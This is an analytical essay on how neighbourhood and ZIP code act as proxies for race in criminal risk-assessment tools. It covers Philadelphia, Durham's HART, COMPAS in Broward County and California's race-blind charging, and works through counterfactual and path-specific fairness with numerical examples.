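Popp reports that excluding race from Berk's early murder model increased forecasting error by roughly 2%, compared with 12% for excluding age. The figure for race may be low partly because the model also used criminal records and the Black share of residents in each person's ZIP code. If so, it measures how little race added to a model that already had good proxies for it, not how much race mattered overall.

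### The dispute over a pretrial tool

In 2016 Philadelphia's courts were developing another tool to help judges set bail or release people before trial. Berk advised the officials to include both race and home ZIP code. City officials told City & State Pennsylvania anonymously that they were leaning towards leaving both out, and Berk expected them to do so. He said that without race and ZIP code, courts would mistakenly detain more people and also mistakenly release more.

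Berk argues that forecasts exist to protect the public, so anyone who wants to discard useful information should say how much harm they will accept in return. He gave Popp the example of two people convicted of the same burglary, one from Mount Airy, where Berk lives, and one from nearby Germantown. He said the data clearly showed that the one from Germantown was more likely to reoffend. When Popp asked whether it was fair to take away someone's liberty over an address, Berk asked how many more homicides people would tolerate in order to drop the variable. The article also raises the question of whether it is fair to expose law-abiding people in Germantown to higher-risk parolees than people in Mount Airy face.

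David Robinson, a consultant at the data ethics firm Team Upturn, disagreed. He pointed out that ZIP codes can stand in for race and that arrests depend partly on where police patrol. He also objected to treating every error as a potential death, since an error may mean only that a defendant missed a court date.

Berk is right that discarding a useful predictor can't improve the best possible forecast, and that the harm may fall on victims, who have as much claim to fairness as defendants. But when he asks about homicides, he assumes an answer that the evidence doesn't provide. The early murder model flagged 1,764 of about 30,000 people in a test sample. Fewer than one in ten of those flagged (137) were charged with murder or attempted murder, and the model missed another 185 people who were. Estimating how many lives a small change in these figures represents would also require knowing how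 many killings closer supervision prevents. Ritter notes that the Philadelphia project evaluated only the forecasts and not the supervision that followed.

Barnes disagreed with Berk about how much accuracy is lost. He agreed that any variable correlated with the outcome can only help this kind of model, but said that the improvement may be too small to notice and that risk tools were accurate without race or ZIP codes. The department's decision to drop ZIP codes from the probation tool fits this view, but it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost.

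Barnes and Hyatt asked whether a predictor like residential location might be acceptable for decisions about supervision or treatment but not for sentencing. The distinction is reasonable. A mistaken High Risk forecast in the probation tool meant closer supervision, which is a burden, but a similar mistake before trial could mean jail for someone who has not been convicted.

### Durham's HART tool

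Barnes also helped build the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a similar tool for Durham Constabulary in England. It was another random forest, and it forecast whether a person in police custody would commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none in the next two years. Officers used it to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that allowed people to avoid prosecution. Checkpoint was for people with a moderate risk of reoffending, so a High Risk forecast could count against someone who wanted to join.

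Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models*, describe HART's 34 predictors. Most concerned the person's criminal history, but two came from the home address. One was the first part of the postcode, which covers a fairly large area. The other was a code from Mosaic, which the credit-checking company Experian produces to sort British households into types for marketing.

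Barnes and Sheena Urwin, a senior member of the Durham force, were among the co-authors. The article warns that if police concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they could start a feedback loop like the one in the patrol simulations, except that it would begin with forecasts about people.

The article also defends the tool by saying that living in a given postcode has no direct effect on the forecast, because the forest combines postcode with all the other predictors. This defence is weak because a variable that works only in combination with others can still change the forecast. If it never did, there would be no reason to include it.

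The Mosaic data caused more controversy. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch drew attention to Mosaic types with names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". A model that uses a category called "Asian Heritage" has an obvious proxy for ethnicity, even if it doesn't use ethnicity itself. The developers were already planning to remove one of the two address predictors, and the force withdrew the Mosaic data.

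Withdrawing it left the postcode in the model and did not resolve the developers' own concern about feedback. In County Durham, where the great majority of residents are white, a postcode is probably a better indicator of poverty than of race. In a segregated American city, the same design would give the model much more information about race.

### COMPAS scores in Broward County

The best figures on what neighbourhood adds to a prediction come from Broward County, Florida, where officials assess almost everyone arrested with a commercial tool called COMPAS. The tool uses criminal records and a questionnaire of more than 100 items, and one of its scores is meant to estimate the chance of a new arrest within two years.

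In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) combined scores that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained for people assessed in 2013 and 2014, addresses and criminal cases from county court records, and census data on the racial make-up, poverty and other features of each neighbourhood, defined as a census tract.

Jabri first worked out how much of each person's score the current charge, criminal history and juvenile record could explain, and then how much of the remainder was associated with neighbourhood. Some versions of the analysis used facts about the tract, such as its poverty rate. Others gave each tract its own effect, which covers anything its residents have in common. Jabri then tested whether neighbourhood helped predict new arrests on people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

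| Measure | Contribution of neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions of new arrests | −0.03 to +0.04 percentage points |
| Variation in scores that the models explained | 3.7 to 6.7% |
| Gap in average scores between Black and white defendants | 19.2 to 23.9% |
| Gap in average scores between defendants with and without a public defender | 9.2 to 18.6% |

Adding neighbourhood produced between three fewer and four more correct predictions per 10,000 defendants, yet it was associated with about a fifth of the racial gap in scores. It also increased overprediction for Black defendants and for those poor enough to need a public defender, and reduced it for everyone else.

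Neighbourhood can have little effect on a model's accuracy but a large effect on the racial gap in false alarms. Suppose that adding it to a model moves 100 people from just below the cutoff for high risk to just above it. These are borderline cases, so perhaps 50 of them will face a new arrest and 50 won't. The model corrects 50 errors and makes 50 new ones, so its accuracy doesn't change. But 50 more people are wrongly labelled high risk, and if most of the 100 came from Black neighbourhoods, most of those 50 are probably Black. If the model also moves 100 borderline people from white neighbourhoods below the cutoff, the total number of false alarms stays the same and only their distribution by race changes.

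This example also shows that the percentage of correct predictions can miss improvements in how a model ranks people by risk. Neighbourhood could improve the ranking of people who are all far above or all far below the cutoff without changing any predictions. Jabri's result is therefore strong evidence that neighbourhood data would barely change how often this kind of model is right, but weaker evidence that neighbourhood contains no further information about risk.

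A bigger limitation is that the COMPAS formula is secret. The company would not comment on its inputs, so Jabri had to infer from the scores which inputs mattered. The models explained 64 to 65% of the variation in scores. COMPAS does ask about crime, gangs and drugs in a person's neighbourhood, but it's not clear whether the answers affect this score. It also asks about friends with criminal records, drug use, work and education, all of which differ between neighbourhoods. Some of the link between neighbourhood and score may come from those questions.

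Jabri's conclusion that the racial gap would be substantially smaller if the tool did not use these variables may be too strong. If home location is linked to the score through questions about friends and jobs, deleting the address and the neighbourhood questions would leave much of that link in place. The 19 to 24% figure is best read as the share of the racial gap associated with where people live, after accounting for their criminal records, however it gets into the score.

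Neighbourhood added surprisingly little to predictions of new *arrests*. If some areas have more police, people there should face more arrests for the same conduct, so an address should help to predict arrests. It may add little because the criminal record already contains this information. Someone who has lived for years in a heavily patrolled area will have more past arrests than someone who behaved the same way elsewhere, so the address adds less to a model that already includes past arrests.

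### Race-blind charging in California

California provides evidence on how much information about race remains after deletion. A 2022 state law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report that doesn't reveal the race of the people involved. The report they read must omit people's names, descriptions of skin colour, and explicit mentions of race or ethnicity. The law does not require removing addresses or other locations.

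In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested both the law and bc2, a program they had built to carry it out. At least half of California's prosecutors' offices use bc2, and it handled at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It uses a language model to remove everything the law requires, as well as hair colour, hairstyle, eye colour, and locations such as streets, ZIP codes, shops and neighbourhoods. It leaves in the county and state, which the prosecutor already knows.

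Removing location from a written report is harder than dropping a column from a table. In a sample of 1,067 police reports from around the country, 97.8% of the narratives mentioned a specific location. An early version of bc2 missed at least one location in 21.6% of them, and the current version does so in 3.8%.

The researchers then asked how well someone could guess race from what was left. They used 1,445 reports, each with a single arrestee whose race was on record; about 55% of the arrestees were white and 36% were Black. A language model read each narrative and rated how strongly many kinds of clue, including names, places, clothing, jobs, cars and ways of speaking, suggested that the person was or wasn't white. A statistical model combined these ratings into a prediction. To imitate each kind of redaction, the researchers dropped the ratings for the clues it would remove and refitted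 the statistical model.

They scored the model on pairs of arrestees from the same county, one white and one non-white. The score was the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the non-white person the higher probability of being non-white. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Information available | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 82.1% |
| After the redactions that the law requires | 70.2% |
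| After the additional redactions in bc2 | 62.7% |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence and the county's population | 52.9% |

Walia and colleagues treat the last row as a floor, because prosecutors can't do their job without these basic facts. After the legally required redactions, the model was still 17.3 points above the floor. The additional redactions removed 7.5 of those points, or 43.1% of the remaining signal (calculated from unrounded figures).

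The 43.1% figure covers location and physical descriptions together, and the study doesn't give a separate share for location. Location may well account for most of it, since almost every narrative mentioned a place and only 23.1% mentioned hair, eyes or skin. But this is only a guess, because a hairstyle can be a strong clue when it appears. The figure is also uncertain because the margins of error for the two levels of redaction overlap slightly. A location in a police report is often the scene of the incident, which may be far from the arrestee's home.

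The test measured how well a language model could guess race, so it doesn't show what a crime model would lose without location. The language model also stood in for experienced prosecutors, who may be better or worse at picking up these clues. Even so, the test is good evidence that removing the most obvious markers of race isn't enough to hide it, and that more than half of the remaining signal is still there after location is removed too.

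Some clues to race remain in the report because prosecutors need the information. The type of crime, for example, may be correlated with race. Walia and her co-authors also argue against rewriting a victim's words to hide a dialect, because the prosecutor should have an accurate account of what people said. Each further deletion makes race harder to guess but also makes the report less informative.

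Hiding race may also fail because of what prosecutors assume when they can't see it. In a county where most arrestees belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor might assume that they all do and treat them all more harshly. No test of redaction would detect this. The researchers recently finished a randomised trial of how hiding race affects actual charging decisions, which should give more direct evidence.

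### Why other variables can take over

A simple model shows how a deleted variable can live on in the others. Let R be a person's record of past arrests and N the arrest rate in their neighbourhood, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the best prediction of future arrests is:

S = 2R + N

Now a developer deletes N and fits the model again. If r is the correlation between R and N, the new prediction is:

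S′ = (2 + r)R

Leaving out home location increases the weight on the arrest record, because that weight now includes part of the neighbourhood's contribution to the prediction as well as the record's own. The average squared error of the predictions rises by 1 − r².

Suppose also that Black residents average 0.5 higher than white residents on R and 0.6 higher on N. With both variables in the model, the racial gap in average predictions is 2 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6. What happens after the deletion depends on r:

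| Correlation between record and neighbourhood (r) | Rise in average squared error | Racial gap before | Racial gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.60 | 1.45 |

Deleting the neighbourhood removes about a third of the gap when the correlation is weak, but it noticeably reduces accuracy. When the correlation is strong, accuracy falls only a little, and the deletion removes less than a tenth of the gap. A small loss of accuracy could therefore mean either that the neighbourhood mattered little in the first place or that the rest of the data already contains the same information. Barnes's remark that some predictors contribute very little fits either explanation. Deleting race itself is no safer, and can create unfairness that wasn't there before.

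Past arrests are an especially problematic substitute for home location. In the invented city of North, East and South, East has more arrests than North only because of policing. If a developer deletes the ZIP code but keeps past arrests, policing still affects the score, through the arrest record instead of the address. East residents will still tend to get higher scores because their records are longer for the same behaviour.

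Deleting the ZIP code may also discard information that many people would want to keep. In South, where the additional crime is real, the ZIP code may contain information about living conditions that isn't in any individual's record. Deleting it removes the part of each route that doesn't appear elsewhere in the data, whether or not anyone objects to that part.

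## What does counterfactual fairness require of a model that uses neighbourhood?

Deleting the ZIP code can leave the influence of race in place, because other variables carry it. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, tests for that influence directly. It requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their race had been different and everything race affects had changed accordingly. Race affects where people live, so a model generally can't use the neighbourhood as it stands. It can use only the part that race doesn't explain, and an analyst needs a causal model to work out what that part is.

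### The definition and the three steps

A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every other race a′:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is race, X is everything else known about the person, including the neighbourhood, and U is the set of unobserved background terms. Ŷ(a, U) is the prediction the person would get with race set to a. The left side is the chance of prediction y for a person of race a with data x. The right side is the chance of the same prediction for the same person if their race had been a′. Both sides are probabilities because the data often don't determine U exactly.

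An analyst works out the right side in three steps:

1. Infer the person's background terms from their actual race and data.
2. Change race in the causal model, leaving the background terms alone.
3. Recompute every variable downstream of race, and then the prediction.

Suppose the arrest rate in a person's neighbourhood is X = 10 + 8A + U, where A is 1 for Black residents and 0 for white residents. If a Black resident lives where the rate is 20, U is 2. Had that resident been white, with U unchanged, the rate would have been 12. A model that uses this rate as the person's score would have given 12 instead of 20, so it isn't counterfactually fair.

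Comparing a Black resident with a white resident of the same ZIP code doesn't test counterfactual fairness, because the two differ in more than race. In this example, a white resident of an area with a rate of 20 has a U of 10, which is different from a Black neighbour's U. Barnes defended the Philadelphia probation tool on the grounds that it scored people with the same data the same way, but this doesn't show that the tool was counterfactually fair.

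### Variables that race doesn't affect

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of race. Changing race in the counterfactual alters only downstream variables, so the model's inputs and prediction stay the same. A model may still use downstream variables if the effects of race on them happen to cancel out, but they generally won't.

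This rule excludes most of what a crime model would use. In the five-variable graph of the ZIP code problem, the ZIP code, policing intensity and living conditions are downstream of race. A criminal record is also downstream of race if neighbourhood affects arrests. The model could then use only age and perhaps a few other facts.

There are three ways to build a model under this restriction, each with stronger assumptions than the last. Level 1 uses only observed variables that race doesn't affect. Level 2 adds a hidden variable, based on knowledge of the subject, and estimates its value for each person. Level 3 specifies the equations fully and uses each variable's residual, which is what remains after subtracting the part that race predicts.

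Kusner and colleagues tested the second and third levels on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and test scores. The root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error, was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. It rose to 0.929 at Level 2, where the hidden variable was the student's knowledge, and to 0.918 at Level 3. Accuracy fell modestly, but the fairness of these predictions depends on whether the causal model is right.

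### The Red Car example

An example from the same paper shows how leaving out race can make a model unfair. An insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. In linear form:

X = αA + βU

Y = γU

X is the preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness, Y is the accident rate, and the Greek letters are fixed weights. Race and aggressiveness are uncorrelated.

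If the insurer leaves out race and fits a regression on X alone, the prediction is λX plus a constant, where v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U:

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U)

Changing a driver's race from a to a′ changes X by α(a′ − a), which changes the prediction by λα(a′ − a). The prediction is therefore unfair, even though the model never used race.

Now suppose the insurer includes race. The first equation gives U = (X − αA)/β, and substituting this into the second gives:

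Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

The regression finds these weights, and its prediction equals γU. If a driver's race changes, the changes in X and the race term cancel exactly, so the prediction is counterfactually fair.

If α = 2, β = 1, γ = 3, the two groups are the same size and U has a variance of 1, then the regression on X alone has λ = 1.5. It predicts 3 more accidents for a driver in the red-car group than for an equally aggressive driver outside it. The regression that includes race predicts 3X − 6A, which is the same for both drivers.

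### The High Crime Regions example

Including race doesn't solve the problem when the neighbourhood itself affects the outcome. Kusner and colleagues return to their imagined city of unevenly policed neighbourhoods. The linear version treats the neighbourhood as a number X, and Y, the arrest outcome, now depends on it with weight θ:

X = αA + βU

Y = γU + θX

Substituting U = (X − αA)/β into the second equation gives the weights that a regression on X and A will find:

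Ŷ = (γ/β + θ)X − (αγ/β)A

For a person of race a, X is αa + βU, so the prediction is:

Ŷ = (γ/β + θ)(αa + βU) − (αγ/β)a = (γ + βθ)U + αθa

The last term, αθa, is the effect of race on arrests through the neighbourhood. It stays in the regression because it helps predict arrests. Changing race from a to a′ changes the prediction by αθ(a′ − a), so the model is not counterfactually fair.

The paper's supplement prints a different coefficient on U, γ − α²θv_A/(βv_U). This can't be right, because the equations have no random error, so the regression must reproduce Y exactly. Omitting the term θVar(X) from the covariance of X and Y produces the printed expression. With the earlier numbers and θ = 1, the correct prediction is 4U + 2a, but the printed expression gives a coefficient on U of 2 instead of 4. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because αθa appears in the prediction either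 way.

A counterfactually fair model would keep (γ + βθ)U and replace αθa with a constant. The analyst finds U by comparing a person's neighbourhood with the one their race would predict. Neighbours of different races can therefore get different fair scores. In a neighbourhood where X is 2, a resident with A = 1 has U = 0 and a resident with A = 0 has U = 2, so their scores differ by 8 points. The resident with A = 0 gets the higher score because their race made the address less likely, so the address counts in the model as evidence of other factors that lead to arrest.

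### What the method assumes about policing

In the high-crime city example, U combines socioeconomic conditions and policing practices. Kusner and colleagues recommend modelling differences in enforcement through U and predicting from U instead of directly from the neighbourhood.

The graph has no arrow from race to U, so it assumes that race doesn't affect any of these factors. This is a poor assumption for policing. If a city patrols a neighbourhood heavily because Black people live there, race affects policing. A model that used U would keep the effect of those patrols, yet it would count as counterfactually fair under the graph. Drawing policing as a separate variable affected by race avoids this, but then the analyst has to measure or estimate it.

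Experiments can't fully confirm the structural equations either, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when the data come from experiments on every variable. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating any such model as provisional.

Their supplement uses records of 38,609 police stops of men in New York City in 2014 to illustrate the difficulty. Police arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. The researchers model arrests, searches and use of force as effects of race and a single hidden factor, "Criminality", which they assume is independent of race. They say they don't claim a solid theoretical basis for this model and offer it only as an illustration.

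The records cover only people whom officers chose to stop. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) shows that such data can make race and drug possession look related when they aren't. Suppose there are 1,000 Black and 1,000 white residents, and 100 people in each group carry drugs. In each group, 200 people look nervous, including 80 of the carriers. If police stop every Black resident but only the nervous white residents, they find drugs on 10% of the Black residents they stop and 40% of the white residents they stop. An analyst with only the stop records couldn't tell that the true possession rates were equal.

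Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) make a broader objection in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. If the background terms are independent of race, and race and the other variables have no common cause, then race behaves as if it were assigned at random. This means that a city's Black residents, had they been white, would on average look just like its white residents. The formal argument concerns sex at birth, which is close to random in the general population, because Fawkes and colleagues think the assumption of random assignment is much less reasonable for race. Even for sex, the assumption can fail in a selected group such as law school applicants, since some male applicants might have been discouraged from applying if they had been born female.

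Parents' race is a common cause because it affects a child's race and, in a segregated city, where the child grows up and what the family can pass on. Kusner and colleagues say that the protected attributes should typically include the mother's race if it appears in the graph. Ricardo Silva, a co-author, later clarified that this was never a requirement and that the choice is a value judgement. A modeller who protects only the person's own race could use inherited wealth as a fair input, even if redlining had reduced it.

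### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so that, for example, equal shares of Black and white residents get high scores. Checking it doesn't require a causal model. If it were equivalent to counterfactual fairness, most of the work of drawing causal graphs and inferring background terms would be unnecessary.

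Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. A counterfactually fair model bases its predictions on background terms. If these are independent of race, they have the same distribution in each racial group, and so do the predictions, which satisfies demographic parity. The fair model in the High Crime Regions example, which uses only U, has this property.

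Second, any model that satisfies parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one by declaring its prediction to be the background term. The new model is counterfactually fair because its prediction is this term, which stays the same when race changes.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the second argument. A background term has to represent part of the process that produced the data, and calling a prediction a background term doesn't make it one. Silva's counterexample is a model that scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If the data in each group follow a normal distribution, the scores have the same distribution in both groups and so satisfy demographic parity. But counterfactual fairness also requires that each person would have had the same score, relative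 to the other group's average, if their race had been different.

Let ρ be the correlation between people's standing in the two worlds. For someone 2 standard deviations above their group's average, their expected standing in the other world is 2ρ. This is 2 if ρ is 1, but only 1 if ρ is 0.5. Each person lives in only one of the two worlds, so ρ can't be estimated from data.

According to Silva, the first argument holds only in a special case. It fails, for instance, if a model uses a variable that is correlated with race but not caused by it, as inherited wealth might be.

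Silva is right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ once the causal model is fixed. Rosenblatt and Witter cite an earlier proof that parity isn't enough in that case, and say they are considering an analyst who can choose the causal model. Their argument is still a useful warning, because an analyst with that freedom could declare almost any predictive model that satisfies parity to be counterfactually fair. A claim of counterfactual fairness is therefore only as credible as the evidence for the causal graph.

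Two simple methods, also tested on the law school data, find each student's position within their own group and assign the grade at the same position in the whole population. Their errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the Level 2 method, and they kept students in the same order within each group. Level 3 was more accurate, with an error of 0.908, but its predictions did not satisfy parity.

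*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the claimed equivalence as established. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, proved a narrower result. Under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity among people with the same background term. In a test on artificial data, a method that enforced only overall parity removed the gap between the groups but left a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness. In these data, a high value in one group corresponded to a low value in the other, so matching high values with high values paired the wrong people.

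In the usual set-up, the background terms are independent of race and the model uses only those terms. A counterfactually fair crime model would then give Black and white residents the same distribution of scores (demographic parity), even if segregation had led to real differences in offending between their neighbourhoods.

### Why blocking every pathway may be too strict

The standard example of this problem comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, recount how a study two years later found no significant difference between the sexes within departments. Women had applied in greater proportions to departments that were hard to get into. Some invented figures show how this can happen:

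| Department | Admission rate for both sexes | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 60% | 800 | 200 |
| Harder | 20% | 200 | 800 |

The two departments admit 52% of the men and 28% of the women, though neither takes sex into account. This outcome still violates counterfactual fairness. A woman who applied to the harder department might have applied to the easier one if she had been a man, which would have raised her chance of admission. Bhadane and colleagues prove that full counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley case.

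If applicants control their choice of department, Kusner and colleagues accept an effect of sex on admission through that choice and object only to a direct effect. Their supplement sketches a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness that blocks only the unfair routes. Loftus and colleagues call accepting the route through department choice "a judgement call", and note that the original Berkeley study described women as "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who gives more weight to that influence could object to both routes.

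The data may not show whether there was a direct effect. An unrecorded trait, such as technical skill, could affect both which department people choose and whether they get in, and differences in skill could then hide discrimination within a department. Allowing for this possibility, Bhadane and colleagues found that figures for the six largest departments were consistent with either direct discrimination or none, so they call the question "undecidable" from the available data.

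ZIP code plays a similar role in a crime model to department in the Berkeley admissions case. But people usually have less control over where they live than over which course they apply for, so the effect of race through ZIP code is harder to excuse as free choice. However, in the invented city of North, East and South, full counterfactual fairness would remove the effect of race on scores through South's additional offences as well as through East's additional patrols.

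Silva addresses the objection that a fair prediction doesn't remove the risk itself. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced may really be more likely to default, and a loan based on a counterfactually fair prediction could leave that person in debt. Silva suggests that governments, charities and lenders should share the cost of such failures. This answer is harder to apply to violent crime, because victims would bear part of the harm and no fund can fully compensate them.

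## How does the path-specific version work, step by step?

The path-specific version of counterfactual fairness changes a person's race along the pathways someone judged unfair, such as the one through policing, and keeps their actual race along the others.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018) named the idea in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* and used the Berkeley admissions case to argue that blocking every pathway can be too strict.

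### Giving one person two races at once

The method needs a prediction for someone who is treated as Black for some purposes and white for others. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) explain the idea using smoking as an example. Cigarettes deliver both smoke and nicotine, which affect health in different ways. Someone who wears a nicotine patch instead of smoking can get as much nicotine as a smoker without inhaling smoke, so the patch separates two pathways that normally occur together.

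They find the same structure in a 1996 US appeals court ruling. The court said the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". For a Black applicant, this means comparing the real decision with the one the employer would have made for a white applicant with the same qualifications. The employer sees the altered race, but the qualifications remain those the applicant has as a Black person.

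A path-specific effect is the part of the effect of race that travels along chosen pathways only. Let a be the baseline (the race that the comparison starts from), a′ the altered race and π the set of chosen pathways. Then:

path-specific effect = E[Ŷ(a′ along π, a elsewhere)] − E[Ŷ(a)]

E means the average over a population. Path-specific counterfactual fairness makes the same comparison for each individual. A prediction satisfies it if, for every possible prediction y:

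P(Ŷ(a′ along π, a elsewhere) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a)

X is everything else known about the person, as before. If π contains every pathway, this is the same as full counterfactual fairness.

To work out which race goes where, an analyst starts at the prediction and works backwards. Chiappa and Gillam give the rule, which comes from earlier work by Shpitser. Suppose that only the policing route in the ZIP code graph is unfair:

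1. The prediction depends on policing (P) and living conditions (C). The arrow from C is not on the unfair pathway, so C keeps its value under the baseline race.
2. The arrow from P is on the unfair pathway, so the analyst looks at what affects P, which is the ZIP code (Z).
3. The arrow from Z to P is on the unfair pathway too, so the analyst looks at what affects Z, which is race.
4. On this pathway, race takes its altered value.

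The result is Ŷ(P(Z(a′)), C(Z(a))), where the ZIP code appears twice with different values. The ZIP code is a recanting witness, a variable where a path to be blocked splits from a path to be kept. When there is a recanting witness, researchers generally can't estimate the effect from data alone. The example below avoids that problem by assuming that the analyst knows the equations.

### One person's score, worked out in full

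Let A be 1 for Black residents and 0 for white residents, and let Z be a number that sums up the ZIP code. Suppose that:

Z = 2A + U_Z

P = Z + U_P

C = 0.5Z + U_C

score = P + 2C

A Black resident has Z = 3, P = 4 and C = 2, so the score is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. To block the policing route, the analyst goes through the same three steps as for full counterfactual fairness, but recomputes only part of the graph:

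1. Infer the background terms. U_Z is 3 − 2 = 1, U_P is 4 − 3 = 1, and U_C is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.
2. Change race from 1 to 0. Z would then have been 1.
3. Recompute policing with the new Z, which gives P = 1 + 1 = 2. Leave C at 2. The score is 2 + 2 × 2 = 6.

To block both routes, the analyst also recomputes living conditions with the new Z. This gives C = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a score of 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

| Routes blocked | Z used for P | Z used for C | P | C | Score |
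|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Policing only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Living conditions only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The original score of 8 is unfair under either judgement, because altering race along the unfair routes changes it. The fair score is 6 if only the policing route is unfair and 4 if both routes are.

Because these equations are linear, the effect of race along a route is the product of the weights on its arrows. That gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 through policing and 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 through living conditions. The other 4 points come from the background terms. U_Z accounts for 2 of them, which the method does not change, because this person lives in an area with a higher Z than their race would predict.

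The separate effects of the two routes don't always add up to their combined effect. Suppose the score were P × C, perhaps because patrols lead to more arrests in places where more people are out of work. The person would still score 8. Blocking either route alone would lower the score by 4 points, to 4, but blocking both would lower it by only 6, to 2. When routes interact like this, there's no single answer to how much of a racial gap comes from policing, even if the analyst knows every equation.

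### Constraining the effect during training

Nabi and Shpitser limit the unfair effect during training. A developer chooses the unfair pathways, estimates the effect along them and sets a tolerance for it. The training algorithm then searches for the model that fits the data best among those whose unfair effect is within the tolerance. Nabi and Shpitser describe the result as a model of a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the real one.

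New people come from the real world, though, so if the effect of sex through marital status is unfair, a woman's actual marital status already reflects some of that unfairness. Nobody knows what her marital status would have been in the fair world, so the model averages over the possibilities. Nabi and Shpitser accept that this ignores known facts about her. They think it's unavoidable, because the original model discriminates by using the information as effectively as possible.

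Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on a standard dataset of 48,842 people, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They wanted to remove the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. In the ordinary model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been about 3.2 times as high if her sex and marital status had been what they would be for a man. When they constrained this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%.

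This is a large loss. The constrained predictions used only a person's sex, age and nationality, and ignored their actual marital status, education, occupation and working hours. Chiappa and Gillam, who used the same dataset, say a dummy classifier, which learns nothing useful about individuals, gets about 74% accuracy. By that standard, the constrained model was no better than guessing the most common answer for everyone.

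Later versions discard less information. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, train the model on past and new cases together, so they don't need to average out the mediators, but developers have to retrain the model whenever new cases arrive. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, start with the most accurate predictor and derive a formula for the adjustment that brings the unfair effect to zero. Their predictor also keeps the mediators as inputs.

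All of these constraints apply to the average effect in a population, which can be zero even if individual effects are not. Suppose changing race along the policing route would raise half the scores by 2 points and lower the other half by 2. The average effect would be zero, but nobody's prediction would meet the individual definition. To address this, *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) proposes a constraint that applies to individuals.

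The mathematics works equally well for any choice of pathways, including the wrong ones. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of hiring for construction work. They think it would be unfair for gender to affect hiring directly or through the number of children an applicant has, but reasonable for it to have an effect through a test of physical strength. However, the formula they give for the effect to be removed is the one for the effect through the strength test, which looks like a slip.

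### Labelling variables as proxies or as resolving

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call judging every pathway separately "tedious in practice", so they label variables as proxies or resolving variables instead. Proxies should not affect the prediction. Resolving variables are influenced by a protected attribute like race or sex in a way that people accept, such as choice of department in the Berkeley case.

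These labels allow two default positions. A sceptic treats every pathway from race as unfair unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with what the paper calls the benevolent viewpoint accepts every pathway unless it passes through a proxy. The two positions differ on pathways that nobody has labelled. For example, if race also affected arrests through school discipline, the sceptic would block that pathway and the other person would keep it.

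To test for proxy discrimination, imagine setting the proxy Q to the same value for everyone, whatever their race. If the predictions have the same distribution whichever value is used, there is no proxy discrimination:

P(Ŷ | do(Q = q)) = P(Ŷ | do(Q = q′))

The expression do(Q = q) means setting the proxy Q to the value q, rather than observing that it has that value. If the proxy affects another input X with weight β, a model can pass the test by using X − βQ, which cancels the proxy's contribution to X. If the proxy affects none of the other inputs, leaving it out of the model is enough to pass.

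In the ZIP code example, a developer could label policing (P) as the proxy. Policing affects no other input, so a model without P passes the test. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a model that still has the ZIP code can use it in place of policing. Its best prediction is then Z + 2C, which gives the Black resident a score of 7. The model still passes because forcing more patrols into an area would not change anyone's ZIP code.

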